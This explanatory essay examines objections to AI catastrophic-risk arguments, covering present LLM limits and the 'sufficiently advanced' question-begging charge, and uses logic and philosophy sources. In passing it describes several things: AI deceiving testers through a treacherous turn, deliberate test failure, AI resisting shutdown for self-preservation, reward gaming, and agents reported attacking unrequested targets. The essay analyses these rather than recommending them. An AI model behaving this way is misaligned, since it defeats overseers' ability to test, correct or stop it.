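# Present Limits of Language Models and the Premise of "Sufficiently Advanced" AI in Risk Arguments

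## Two objections to arguments about advanced AI

Arguments that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern systems more capable than any that exist today. Critics raise two main objections. Some hold that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have lasting limits, so the feared systems will not arrive. Others hold that the arguments assume "sufficiently advanced" AI without showing that anyone will build it. People often confuse the two objections, but they are different claims and require different evidence.

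Both objections appeared in a public dispute in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at "greater than 10 percent" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Four days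 after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed.

Within two days of Coxon's posts, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that scaling up language models would not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence. He also dismissed talk of AI that improves itself as "a rhetorical crutch". This second objection is to how other people argue, so it could be fair even if his prediction about scaling turned out wrong.

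Some critics instead question the motives of the people making the arguments. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products look all-powerful, and Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the real problem is the framing, which the industry has been free to set. They may be right, but as Samrat X and Sharma point out, AI could be deadly even if AI executives are trying to fool the public. A suspect motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

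### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it slightly. Any ability the network has in grammar or chemistry comes from billions or trillions of these corrections rather than from rules that people wrote.

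The common description of an LLM as a text predictor fits only the first stage of its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes this stage as pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improved results most in fields where someone can verify each step.

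An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) describes how agents work. A program sends the model a description of the goal and the current state and requests the next step. The program carries out the step the model returns, records the result, and repeats the process. Developers call this software "scaffolding", and it may include a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. Millions of programmers use such agents every day.

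This matters for any claim about what LLMs cannot do. A bare model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, yet an agent built on it can write notes to a file and read them in the morning. A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, and the scaffolding is one of the conditions. (What a system *tends* to do is a separate matter, its propensity.)

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

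Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though people draw the line in different places. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) quote OpenAI's description, "a system that can solve human-level problems", alongside one from DeepMind that doesn't specify a level. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive tasks. One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next.

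Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising is disputed. Bales and colleagues think the risk argument does not depend on this assumption. In their view, it requires a system to be very good at the various tasks that are useful for gaining power, but not to be conscious or have humanlike desires. They suggest "supercapability" as a better term.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Official definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. The strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025),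 refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen with a single runaway model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active cases, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them, and passive cases, which require much less capable AI because people simply hand over control.

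### A generic risk argument

Bales and colleagues organise the case for catastrophic risk around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would build them. Put in the order in which the claims depend on one another, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build AI systems with certain abilities, such as long-range planning, deception and skill at breaking into computers.
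2. Some of these systems will have aims at odds with ours.
3. Their abilities will let them resist correction.
4. The result will be catastrophic.

The first step is the capability premise. Its defenders argue that useful systems bring money and military advantage, so companies and governments compete to build them and pay too little attention to safety. Some developers might not believe the warnings. Others might see a system behave well in testing and learn too late that it behaves differently in use.

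In the step about conflicting aims, an "aim" need only be a stable tendency to bring about some result. Training can produce the wrong aim in at least two ways. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One team rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and its boat circled endlessly to collect them and never won the race. Second, the system may learn too broad a lesson from a suitable reward. Researchers trained another system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which it kept doing in places that had no monsters. These failures are not alarming in themselves. The worry comes from combining them with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with a very wide range of final goals. Money, computing power and staying switched on would then help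 a capable system pursue even an odd aim. Philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds, and for which subgoals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the abilities that seem relevant to an AI system resisting correction: acting autonomously on long plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, recognizing when it is being tested, evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself. Bales and colleagues add two routes that depend less on exceptional ability. Software is easy to copy, so systems that are only competent could become very numerous. People might also willingly give up power, as when a military hands its drones to an AI. Even a system with these abilities and bad aims needs access and permissions before it can do harm. People can grant or withhold these, but a system could also steal them.

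People who make this argument think such systems could cause a catastrophe because they would compete with humans for resources and influence, and might disempower humans to prevent interference.

The chain has a simple arithmetic. Write C for "such systems get built", M for "some have conflicting aims", R for "they can resist correction" and D for "disaster follows". The chance of disaster by this route is

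P(C) × P(M given C) × P(R given C and M) × P(D given C, M and R).

A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. If Hubinger's figure rested on this argument alone, he would have to put the chance that such systems get built within a decade above 10 percent, whatever he thought of the other steps. This is why critics attack the capability premise so often: if they could show that its probability is close to zero, they would not need to address aims or correction.

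### The argument from present limits

The objection from the limits of LLMs tries to do exactly this. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- L1: LLMs lack some ability.
- L2: They will go on lacking it.
- L3: No other kind of system will gain it in the period that matters.
- L4: Loss of control requires it.

If all four hold, loss of control will not happen in that period. The reasoning is valid as long as "it" refers to the same ability throughout, but that is easy to get wrong when making the objection.

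A critic who supports L1 with one ability and L4 with another has not made an argument. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* closed its evidence in December 2025, most experts agreed that AI could not do useful physical work such as housekeeping, or carry out multi-day projects independently. If the ability is housekeeping, L1 looked secure at that date, but L4 is implausible because nothing on the list of relevant abilities involves housework. L4 is much more plausible for long autonomous projects, because the same experts thought that loss of control would probably require sustained independent operation. But L2 is then doubtful, because they also reported that the time horizon of AI agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

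Much of the risk literature accepts some version of L1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited and repeated that judgment in August. The judgment rests on evidence from 2025 and is now dated, but it never conflicted with the risk argument, which is about later systems. Pointing to a present failure does little against that argument unless someone also defends L2 and L3.

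L3 deserves more attention than it usually gets. Critics such as Newport and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focus on LLMs, but a flaw specific to LLMs doesn't affect other designs. L3 is also a stronger claim over a longer period. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Bales and colleagues cite, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent. The claim that nobody will find a better design by 2070 is much harder to defend than the same claim about 2030.

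L4, finally, depends on which disaster one has in mind. Amodei warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Such a swarm would need numbers and hacking skill, but it would not obviously need to be superintelligent. Lacking an ability that only a superintelligence requires would therefore not rule out this disaster.

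### The question-begging charge

One objection is that risk arguments beg the question, meaning that they assume what they set out to prove. It targets the phrase "sufficiently advanced", which is common in the literature. Bales and colleagues, for instance, write that one might expect "sufficiently advanced goal-directed AI systems" to pursue power-seeking subgoals. If the phrase means "advanced enough to defeat human correction", then a sufficiently advanced system could defeat human correction by definition, and that claim gives no reason to expect such a system to exist. An argument can still reasonably claim that such a system would be dangerous if anyone built it. It begs the question only if it then assumes, without giving reasons, that someone will.

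Someone who argues from present limits claims that the capability premise is false, so P(C) in the formula above is close to zero. Someone who makes the question-begging charge claims only that the premise is unsupported, because nobody has given a reason for any particular value of P(C).

David Thorstad has raised both objections to an argument by David Chalmers. Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI would lead to AI far beyond the human level, relying on the idea that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. According to Bales and colleagues, Thorstad replied on empirical grounds that the rapid growth in AI capabilities should soon level off, which, if correct, counts against Chalmers's conclusion. He also replied that Chalmers had not given enough support for the proportionality idea, an objection that would hold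 even if growth never slowed.

The two objections therefore need different replies. A defender can answer the objection that the premise is unsupported with trend data or an account of how the abilities would come about, though this may not prove the premise. To answer the objection that the premise is false, the defender has to find the weak link among L1 to L4. An argument with an unsupported premise may still have a true conclusion, and pointing out the missing support does not make anyone safer. "LLMs will never do this, and nothing else will either" is also a forecast, and a critic who merely asserts it has supported it no better than a defender who merely asserts the premise.

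### Two senses of "moot"

Critics who call the risk arguments moot may mean that the conclusion is false, because the advanced systems that people might lose control of will not be built. Or they may mean that the conclusion is or might be true but has no bearing on what anyone should decide now.

The claim of falsehood is stronger because it requires L2 and L3 to hold for the whole period the risk argument covers, which for some versions is indefinite. The claim of irrelevance requires them to hold for only a few years, but it also assumes that any worthwhile preparation can wait until the systems are closer. L1 to L4 do not establish this assumption, which depends on how long safety research and regulation take and how much warning people would get.

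Amodei once thought the matter could wait. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that his September essay calls the letter premature because models at the time could not act as coherent agents, let alone deceive people or run cyberattacks. He wrote that studying the dangers of misalignment in them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind about the timing after AI systems had begun to help build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. If he was right both times, the risk argument was moot, in the sense of being irrelevant, in 2023 but no longer was by 2026.

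## What it means to beg the question

In everyday English, "begs the question" often means only that something raises a question. In logic, it means that an argument assumes what it has to prove. The objection to "sufficiently advanced" uses the logical meaning, so whether it succeeds depends on exactly what is wrong with such an argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately. The argument is that everyone should have unbounded freedom of speech because the community benefits when each person has unlimited liberty to express opinions. The premise repeats the conclusion in other words. The argument is valid, since any statement follows from itself, but it gives someone who is unsure about free speech no reason to favour it.

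In harder cases the premise and the conclusion are different claims, and philosophers disagree about what makes the argument bad.

### The dialectical and epistemic accounts

On the dialectical account, an argument is a move in a debate, and a premise is unfair if it assumes what the opponent disputes. Suppose two people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. If one of them argues "capital punishment is murder, so it is wrong", she treats the disputed point as settled.

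This account makes it too easy to accuse someone of begging the question. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject at least one premise, or contradict themselves. If a premise were unfair whenever the opponent disputed it, every valid argument would beg the question against every consistent opponent. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat will dispute photographs taken from space, but the photographs are still good evidence. Likewise, Newport's doubts about superintelligence don't turn every argument for it into a fallacy. More careful versions avoid this problem. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed ten rules for reasonable discussion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone breaks them by refusing to defend a view when asked. On this version, the arguer is at fault for refusing, and an opponent's disagreement alone is not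 enough.

On the epistemic account, what matters is whether anyone can know the premise without first knowing the conclusion. The philosopher John Biro gave this example:

1. All members of the committee are old Etonians (former pupils of Eton College).
2. Fortesque is a member of the committee.
3. So Fortesque is an old Etonian.

If the only way to establish the first premise is to look up where every member went to school, one has to look up Fortesque too, and the argument adds nothing. But if the committee has a bylaw that only old Etonians may join, one can learn where Fortesque went to school by reading the bylaw. The argument has the same wording and logic in both cases, and only the available evidence differs.

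Supporters of the epistemic account disagree about whether begging the question depends on the premises or on the person arguing. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Juho Ritola, 2009) compares the two versions. On Biro's version, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises except by way of the conclusion. According to Ritola, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong held in a 1999 paper that an argument begs the question if someone's belief in the premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on their reason for believing the conclusion.

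Ritola illustrates the difference with the argument that Jones has never married, so he is a bachelor. Someone who has seen in the municipal records that Jones never married can use this argument properly. Someone else might have guessed from Jones's looks that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and forgotten where the idea came from. If that person now offers "he has never married" as proof that Jones is a bachelor, the reasoning is circular.

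Ritola wants to keep both versions, because an argument can be defective even if nobody yet believes its conclusion. Biro's version is more useful for published arguments about AI, because readers can check a writer's data even though the writer may have started to fear AI after watching a film and found the data later.

### A test for circular arguments

The two accounts suggest a practical test. An argument begs the question if someone who doubts the conclusion could not have an independent reason to accept the premise. The test takes the idea of a doubter from the dialectical account and the idea of an independent reason from the epistemic one.

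An argument isn't circular just because an opponent refuses to look at the evidence, since another doubter could look. Passing the test shows only that evidence could bear on the premise. Someone still has to find that evidence to learn whether the premise is true.

Four other problems look similar but need different remedies.

A premise is unsupported if nobody has given a reason for it, although somebody could. "AI agents will run companies by 2030" is unsupported if a writer simply asserts it, but a doubter could examine how well agents do the work of running a company. Ritola treats begging the question as a special case of using an unwarranted premise, and most arguments that use one are not circular. Thorstad, for example, objected that Chalmers gave too little support for his proportionality idea, not that his argument was circular.

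A statement that is true by definition is harmless until someone uses it as evidence about the world. A superintelligence outperforms the best people by definition, but that does not show that anyone will build one, just as the definition of "unicorn" does not show that unicorns exist.

Equivocation is a change of meaning halfway through an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neat example. Death is "the end of life" in the sense that life stops there, and happiness is "the end of life" in the sense of its purpose, but it doesn't follow that the two are the same. An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way:

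1. Companies are building advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI can overpower humanity.
3. So companies are building AI that can overpower humanity.

"Advanced" may mean "good at many tasks" in the first line and "powerful enough to defeat us" in the second, which would be equivocation. If it means "good at many tasks" in both lines, the second line needs evidence, and if it means "powerful enough to defeat us" in both, the first line already contains the conclusion.

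Begging the question is different from being unfalsifiable. A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. "Superintelligence will arrive one day" comes close, because no year without superintelligence can refute it. But a doubter could have independent reasons to believe it, so an argument for it need not be circular. Conversely, Eton's records could easily refute "Fortesque is an old Etonian", even when the argument for it begs the question.

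### Two arguments about advanced AI

Consider first an argument that defines its way to the conclusion:

1. "Advanced AI" means AI able to overpower humanity.
2. People will build advanced AI.
3. So people will build AI able to overpower humanity.

The first premise only defines "advanced AI." Substituting that definition into the second premise turns that premise into the conclusion, as in Whately's example. Someone who doubts the conclusion therefore has no independent reason to accept the second premise. There may be good evidence that people will build such systems, but that evidence would support the conclusion directly, and calling them "advanced AI" would add nothing.

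Now consider an argument that names abilities:

1. An AI system could escape human correction if it could carry out month-long plans unsupervised, break into well-defended computers and recognise when people were testing it.
2. Test results and trends suggest that people will build systems with these abilities by 2035.
3. So people will probably build systems that could escape human correction by 2035.

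Someone who thinks that people will always be able to switch AI off can accept the measurements used as evidence that AI will be able to carry out long plans. Researchers timed people on tasks and checked which tasks AI agents completed, a procedure that doesn't assume anyone will lose control. Up to 2025, the agents' time horizon doubled about every seven months. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would grow from a working day (8 hours) to a working month (about 170 hours) in between four and five doublings, or a little over two and a half years. The second premise would need similar evidence for the other two abilities.

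This argument passes the test but may still be wrong. The trend could flatten, or the three abilities might not be enough, perhaps because the people defending computers would have equally capable AI. These are factual disagreements that evidence can settle.

The argument would become circular again if a writer added "the ability to defeat any safeguard" to the list of abilities. The first premise would then be true by definition, and the second would assert nearly everything in dispute. A trend in the length of tasks would do little to support that second premise.

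### Supposing something is not asserting it

A fire-safety engineer can suppose that a fire breaks out on the third floor, and work out whether everyone could leave in time, without predicting a fire. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, mathematicians suppose that it is. In both cases the result is a conditional, a statement of the form "if this, then that", which someone can accept while thinking the "if" clause is false.

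The essay *a country of geniuses in a data centre* is unusually explicit that its conclusion depends on its premises. It starts from a family of philosophical views and derives the conclusion that humans would eventually have no thoughts or experiences, even in what is sometimes called the best case for AI. It argues only that these views lead to that conclusion, and notes that a reader who finds the conclusion too implausible can reject the views instead.

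A writer who asks what a sufficiently advanced AI would do has not begged the question. The answer helps to estimate the factors that come after P(C) in the formula for the chance of disaster, but not P(C) itself. The writer begs the question by later assuming that such an AI will exist without having given any evidence for it.

### Floridi's Four Horsemen

A conditional can also be true but useless. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but adds that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. His 2016 Aeon essay for general readers, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, compares the future of AI to a dark room, where one can either panic about monsters or turn on the light.

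Saying that superintelligence "could" appear doesn't help much either. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), a longer version of the essay, separates two uses of the word. Someone who lives in Japan should prepare for an earthquake because one could happen there. You could also be the first immortal human, but only in the sense that the idea isn't contradictory, which is no reason to prepare for it.

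Floridi is right that the "if" clause needs its own evidence, and that some popular evidence is poor. A colleague once argued to him that people had wrongly thought flying was impossible, so they might be wrong about AI too. Floridi replied that the same reasoning would support immortality. He is just as wary of extending growth curves, and repeats a joke from The Economist that turkeys will be bigger than the planet within 6,000 years, because the average American turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30 pounds in 2014. A trend supports a forecast only if there is reason to expect it to continue.

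Floridi's comparison goes wrong when he uses it to dismiss the risk. It holds only if the evidence that superintelligence will appear is as bad as the evidence for the Four Horsemen, and the two sides disagree about that. Someone who doubts his conclusion has no reason to accept the comparison in advance. Unlike the Horsemen, superintelligence is something companies are spending heavily to build.

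Floridi says he would change his mind if something in current or foreseeable computer science made ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. In 2022 he saw nothing that did. He pointed out that no program had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers to questions, and he wrote that smart technologies had as much intelligence as an abacus, which is none. By September 2026, AI systems were helping to build their own successors. This is the kind of evidence he asked for, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming. His 2022 verdict is now out of date, but his point about conditionals still stands.

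### Danaher and the AI that hides its aims

A different problem with some risk arguments is that they seem to make evidence of safety worthless. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher explains this problem by comparing it to a debate about God.

The problem of evil is an old argument against God's existence. A good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering seems to serve no such purpose, as when a deer burns to death in a forest fire that nobody sees. So it probably serves none, and God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists accept that the suffering seems pointless but deny that we can infer that it is. They argue that our minds are limited and that God may have reasons beyond our understanding.

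Danaher finds the same move in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics of Bostrom proposed keeping an AI in a closed environment, testing it repeatedly, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a clever AI with hostile aims would behave well during testing so that people would release it, and would reveal its aims only once it was too strong to stop. He called this the treacherous turn. Such an AI might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. On this view, an AI's seeming safe doesn't show that it is safe, just as, for the sceptical theist, an evil's seeming pointless doesn't show that it is pointless.

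Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. If suffering may always serve some hidden good, someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree cannot know whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may cause similar problems, though only in our dealings with AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, or Google's self-driving car, was already superintelligent in 2015 and waiting for its chance.

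This leads to a dilemma. We could call the result absurd, since we rely on past experience with machines all the time and it mostly works. Bostrom's idea would then need revising. Danaher compares the idea to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is hard to refute but which everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. Or we could accept the result, in which case Bostrom is not worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. Danaher doesn't choose between these options. He concludes that people in this debate need to settle how likely a possibility must be before it deserves attention, and suggests in passing that a risk of 5 or 10 percent may be enough where extinction is at stake.

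Passing a test is weaker evidence that an AI system is safe if hostile systems can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are hostile and that all 90 safe ones pass. If the hostile systems can't tell when people are testing them, perhaps only 2 of the 10 pass. Then 2 of the 92 systems that pass are hostile, so passing reduces the chance that a system is hostile from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If every hostile system recognises the test and behaves well, all 100 pass, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

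In the second case, passing the test is no reason to trust the system more or less. The case for shutting down all research therefore needs some other reason to think that hostile systems are common enough to justify it. The comparison with Hume is also hasty, because his doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, whereas Bostrom's applies only to systems that can recognise a test and plan around it. Whether a particular system can do this is a factual question. Testing for the ability is harder if a system might hide it, but the mere possibility of a hidden ability is no better supported than the possibility of inheriting a fortune from an unknown relative, Floridi's example of something possible but not worth planning around.

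The argument "This system behaves well, so it must be hiding its hostility" begs the question, because only someone who already believes the system is hostile would read its behaviour that way. The conditional claim that good behaviour is weak evidence when a system can recognise tests does not have this problem, since anyone can accept it, including people who think AI is safe.

### Machines that fail by definition

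Critics of AI can make the same mistake. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing discussed "arguments from various disabilities", in which critics grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

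Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he suspected they were generalising from experience. They had seen thousands of machines, all built for narrow purposes, and concluded that machines had to be like that. He compared them to English children who hear only English and decide there is no point in learning French. He also thought many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small memories of earlier machines.

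This kind of generalisation is weak, but it isn't circular, because someone who doubts that machines have lasting limits can still accept that all machines so far have had limits. It is weak because those machines are a poor guide to ones that nobody has built yet.

Turing also described a reaction that does lead to circular reasoning. People are seldom impressed when they are shown that a machine can do one of the things on the list and told how it works, because the method must be mechanical and so seems to them "really rather base". A critic who then assumes that nothing mechanical really thinks can conclude that machines can't think, but has given someone who doubts that conclusion no reason to accept the assumption. A critic can avoid the circle by arguing for the assumption, as some philosophers do when they claim that computers only manipulate symbols and that manipulating symbols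 can never amount to understanding them. That claim may be wrong, but a doubter can examine it. Floridi, who is himself skeptical of superintelligence, complains that some disbelievers keep changing their claims about what computers cannot do.

Floridi's own position shows that winning the argument this way might achieve little. He holds that machines do more and more things better than we do, without thinking at all, and expects some of their future tasks to be beyond human ability. He regards any disagreement over whether to call this thinking as a dispute about words. But the risk argument doesn't depend on the word, because a program could break into a power station without "really" thinking.

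People now make the same kind of argument about language models, saying that they cannot plan because they only predict text. If "planning" means something no text predictor could do, the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means producing a series of steps that reaches a goal, anyone can test the claim by giving a model a goal and checking whether its steps work.

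## What risk arguments mean by "sufficiently advanced"

A writer who claims that sufficiently advanced AI would be dangerous may mean any of three things. On the threshold reading, AI becomes dangerous once it reaches some level of ability. On the definition reading, "sufficiently advanced" means able to do the dangerous thing. On the list reading, the phrase is shorthand for specific abilities, such as planning over months or breaking into well-defended computers.

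The claim is empty only if it is read as a definition. Read as a threshold claim, it could be false, because there might be no level of ability at which an AI system could defeat human correction. It could also be true but of no practical interest if nobody will ever build a system that reaches the threshold, even if we know roughly where the threshold is. A threshold claim therefore supports the capability premise only alongside evidence that people will build such a system.

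Writers can slide from one reading of "sufficiently advanced" to another without noticing. Suppose a critic describes a powerful system that did no harm, and the writer replies that it wasn't sufficiently advanced. The reply is fair if the writer can name an ability the system lacked. If the only evidence is that the system did no harm, the writer has turned the threshold into a definition, under which only harmful systems count as sufficiently advanced. So the same sentence can pass or fail the independent-reason test (whether someone who doubts the conclusion could have separate grounds for the premise), depending on how its author would defend it.

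### Machines defined by what they can do

The best-known early definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the passage.

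The definition alone does not guarantee better machines, because a machine that designs better than any one person may still design worse than the large team that built it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes the general point that outperforming the best individual workers does not imply outperforming the best human groups with the best available technology. The explosion also depends on the assumption that the gains don't shrink from one generation of machines to the next, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality idea that Thorstad challenged.

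None of this shows that anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine, and Good didn't claim that it did. He separately predicted that it was "more probable than not" that people would build one within the twentieth century, which the website Boys Who Cried AI lists among its failed predictions. He thought they would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. A doubter could assess that theory on its merits, so Good did not beg the question. His date was wrong, but his conditional claim about what such a machine could do didn't depend on the date.

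Good's definition also leaves open whether the machine would be dangerous. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, he called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar definition. In the wording Carlsmith quotes, a superintelligence is a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. This requires the mind to think better than we do, but doesn't mention defeating us. Bostrom connects thinking better with defeating us through a list of six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system need not start with all six, since one that was very good at improving its own intelligence might acquire the others.

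This list makes Bostrom's argument much easier to check, because people can measure how well AI systems find flaws in software without first deciding whether AI will take over. The word "superpower" is less helpful, because it blurs a distinction that Carlsmith credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. A supercapability is great skill at a task, while a superpower is skill great enough to prevail over whatever opposes it. A skilled hacker's success depends on the defences of the time, which AI may also have improved. If "hacking superpower" means "able to get past any defence people will have", including it in the list assumes that AI would prevail, which the list was supposed to explain.

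Bostrom devotes a separate chapter to the routes by which people might reach superintelligence. Support for the capability premise has to come from that chapter, because he doesn't rely on the definition to show that superintelligence will exist.

### Thresholds without a figure

In his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that certain "drives" would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, such as self-protection, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

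Omohundro illustrated self-protection with a chess-playing robot. The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced this argument to a single "if" sentence that never mentions how advanced the robot is, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

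The short version describes what the robot *should* do given its goal, while the original paper predicts what advanced systems *will* do. "Sufficiently advanced" therefore has to include whatever makes a system actually do what it should. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows that skill and a clear goal are not enough. It played superbly and pursued a clear goal, but as Carlsmith notes, its model of the world covered only the Go board. It had no representation of the off switch, so it couldn't plan around it.

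The claim is better if it names what AlphaGo lacked. In *AGI-08 Talk* (posted in 2009), Omohundro made one drive, a system's tendency to clarify its own goals, depend on "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". A similar claim about self-protection would be that a system tends to resist being switched off if it pursues a goal, can foresee that being off would defeat the goal, and has some means of preventing the shutdown. Someone who thinks AI is safe can accept this claim and advise against building systems that meet all three conditions.

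The rewritten claim no longer applies to systems "of any design", because some designs would never meet the three conditions however much computing power they had. Omohundro told his audience that the argument covered "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those discussed at the conference. Calling the exceptions "not sufficiently powerful" would make that claim true by definition. People are a difficult case too. Most of us could pursue our aims more easily with more money, yet many people turn down better-paid work. A defender of Omohundro could explain this by saying that people have many competing goals, but replying that people aren't advanced enough would explain nothing.

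Later work made the condition more explicit. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but mainly philosophical, and set out a mathematical version. They describe what a "sufficiently powerful agent" would do "assuming it could find some way" to do it. Such a proof can show which actions would serve a goal, but it assumes the agent can carry them out.

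Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a stronger threshold claim in "AGI Ruin" (2022). He claims that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and even a modest channel for affecting the world would easily gain overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure. The claim is trivial if "sufficiently high" means "high enough to do that", but as a threshold claim it is bold, because it implies that better thinking could overcome shortages of equipment, materials and time.

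Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave two reasons for believing something like this, and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, collected them in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). First, the hard part of building nanomachines, tiny machines that assemble things from molecules, is very probably the thinking. Cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins to order, so a mind that understood proteins well enough could use those ribosomes. Second, the rewards of better thinking come in jumps. Working out 90 percent of how a nanomachine would behave does not produce a machine with 90 percent of the effect. Soares expected that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers would let him do things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds would not.

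The second is a good reason to expect thresholds on particular tasks, but it doesn't show where they are. Yudkowsky's argument passes the independent-reason test when read this way, because a biochemist could judge the claim about nanomachines without any opinion on AI takeover. However, a few lines about ribosomes are weak evidence for that claim.

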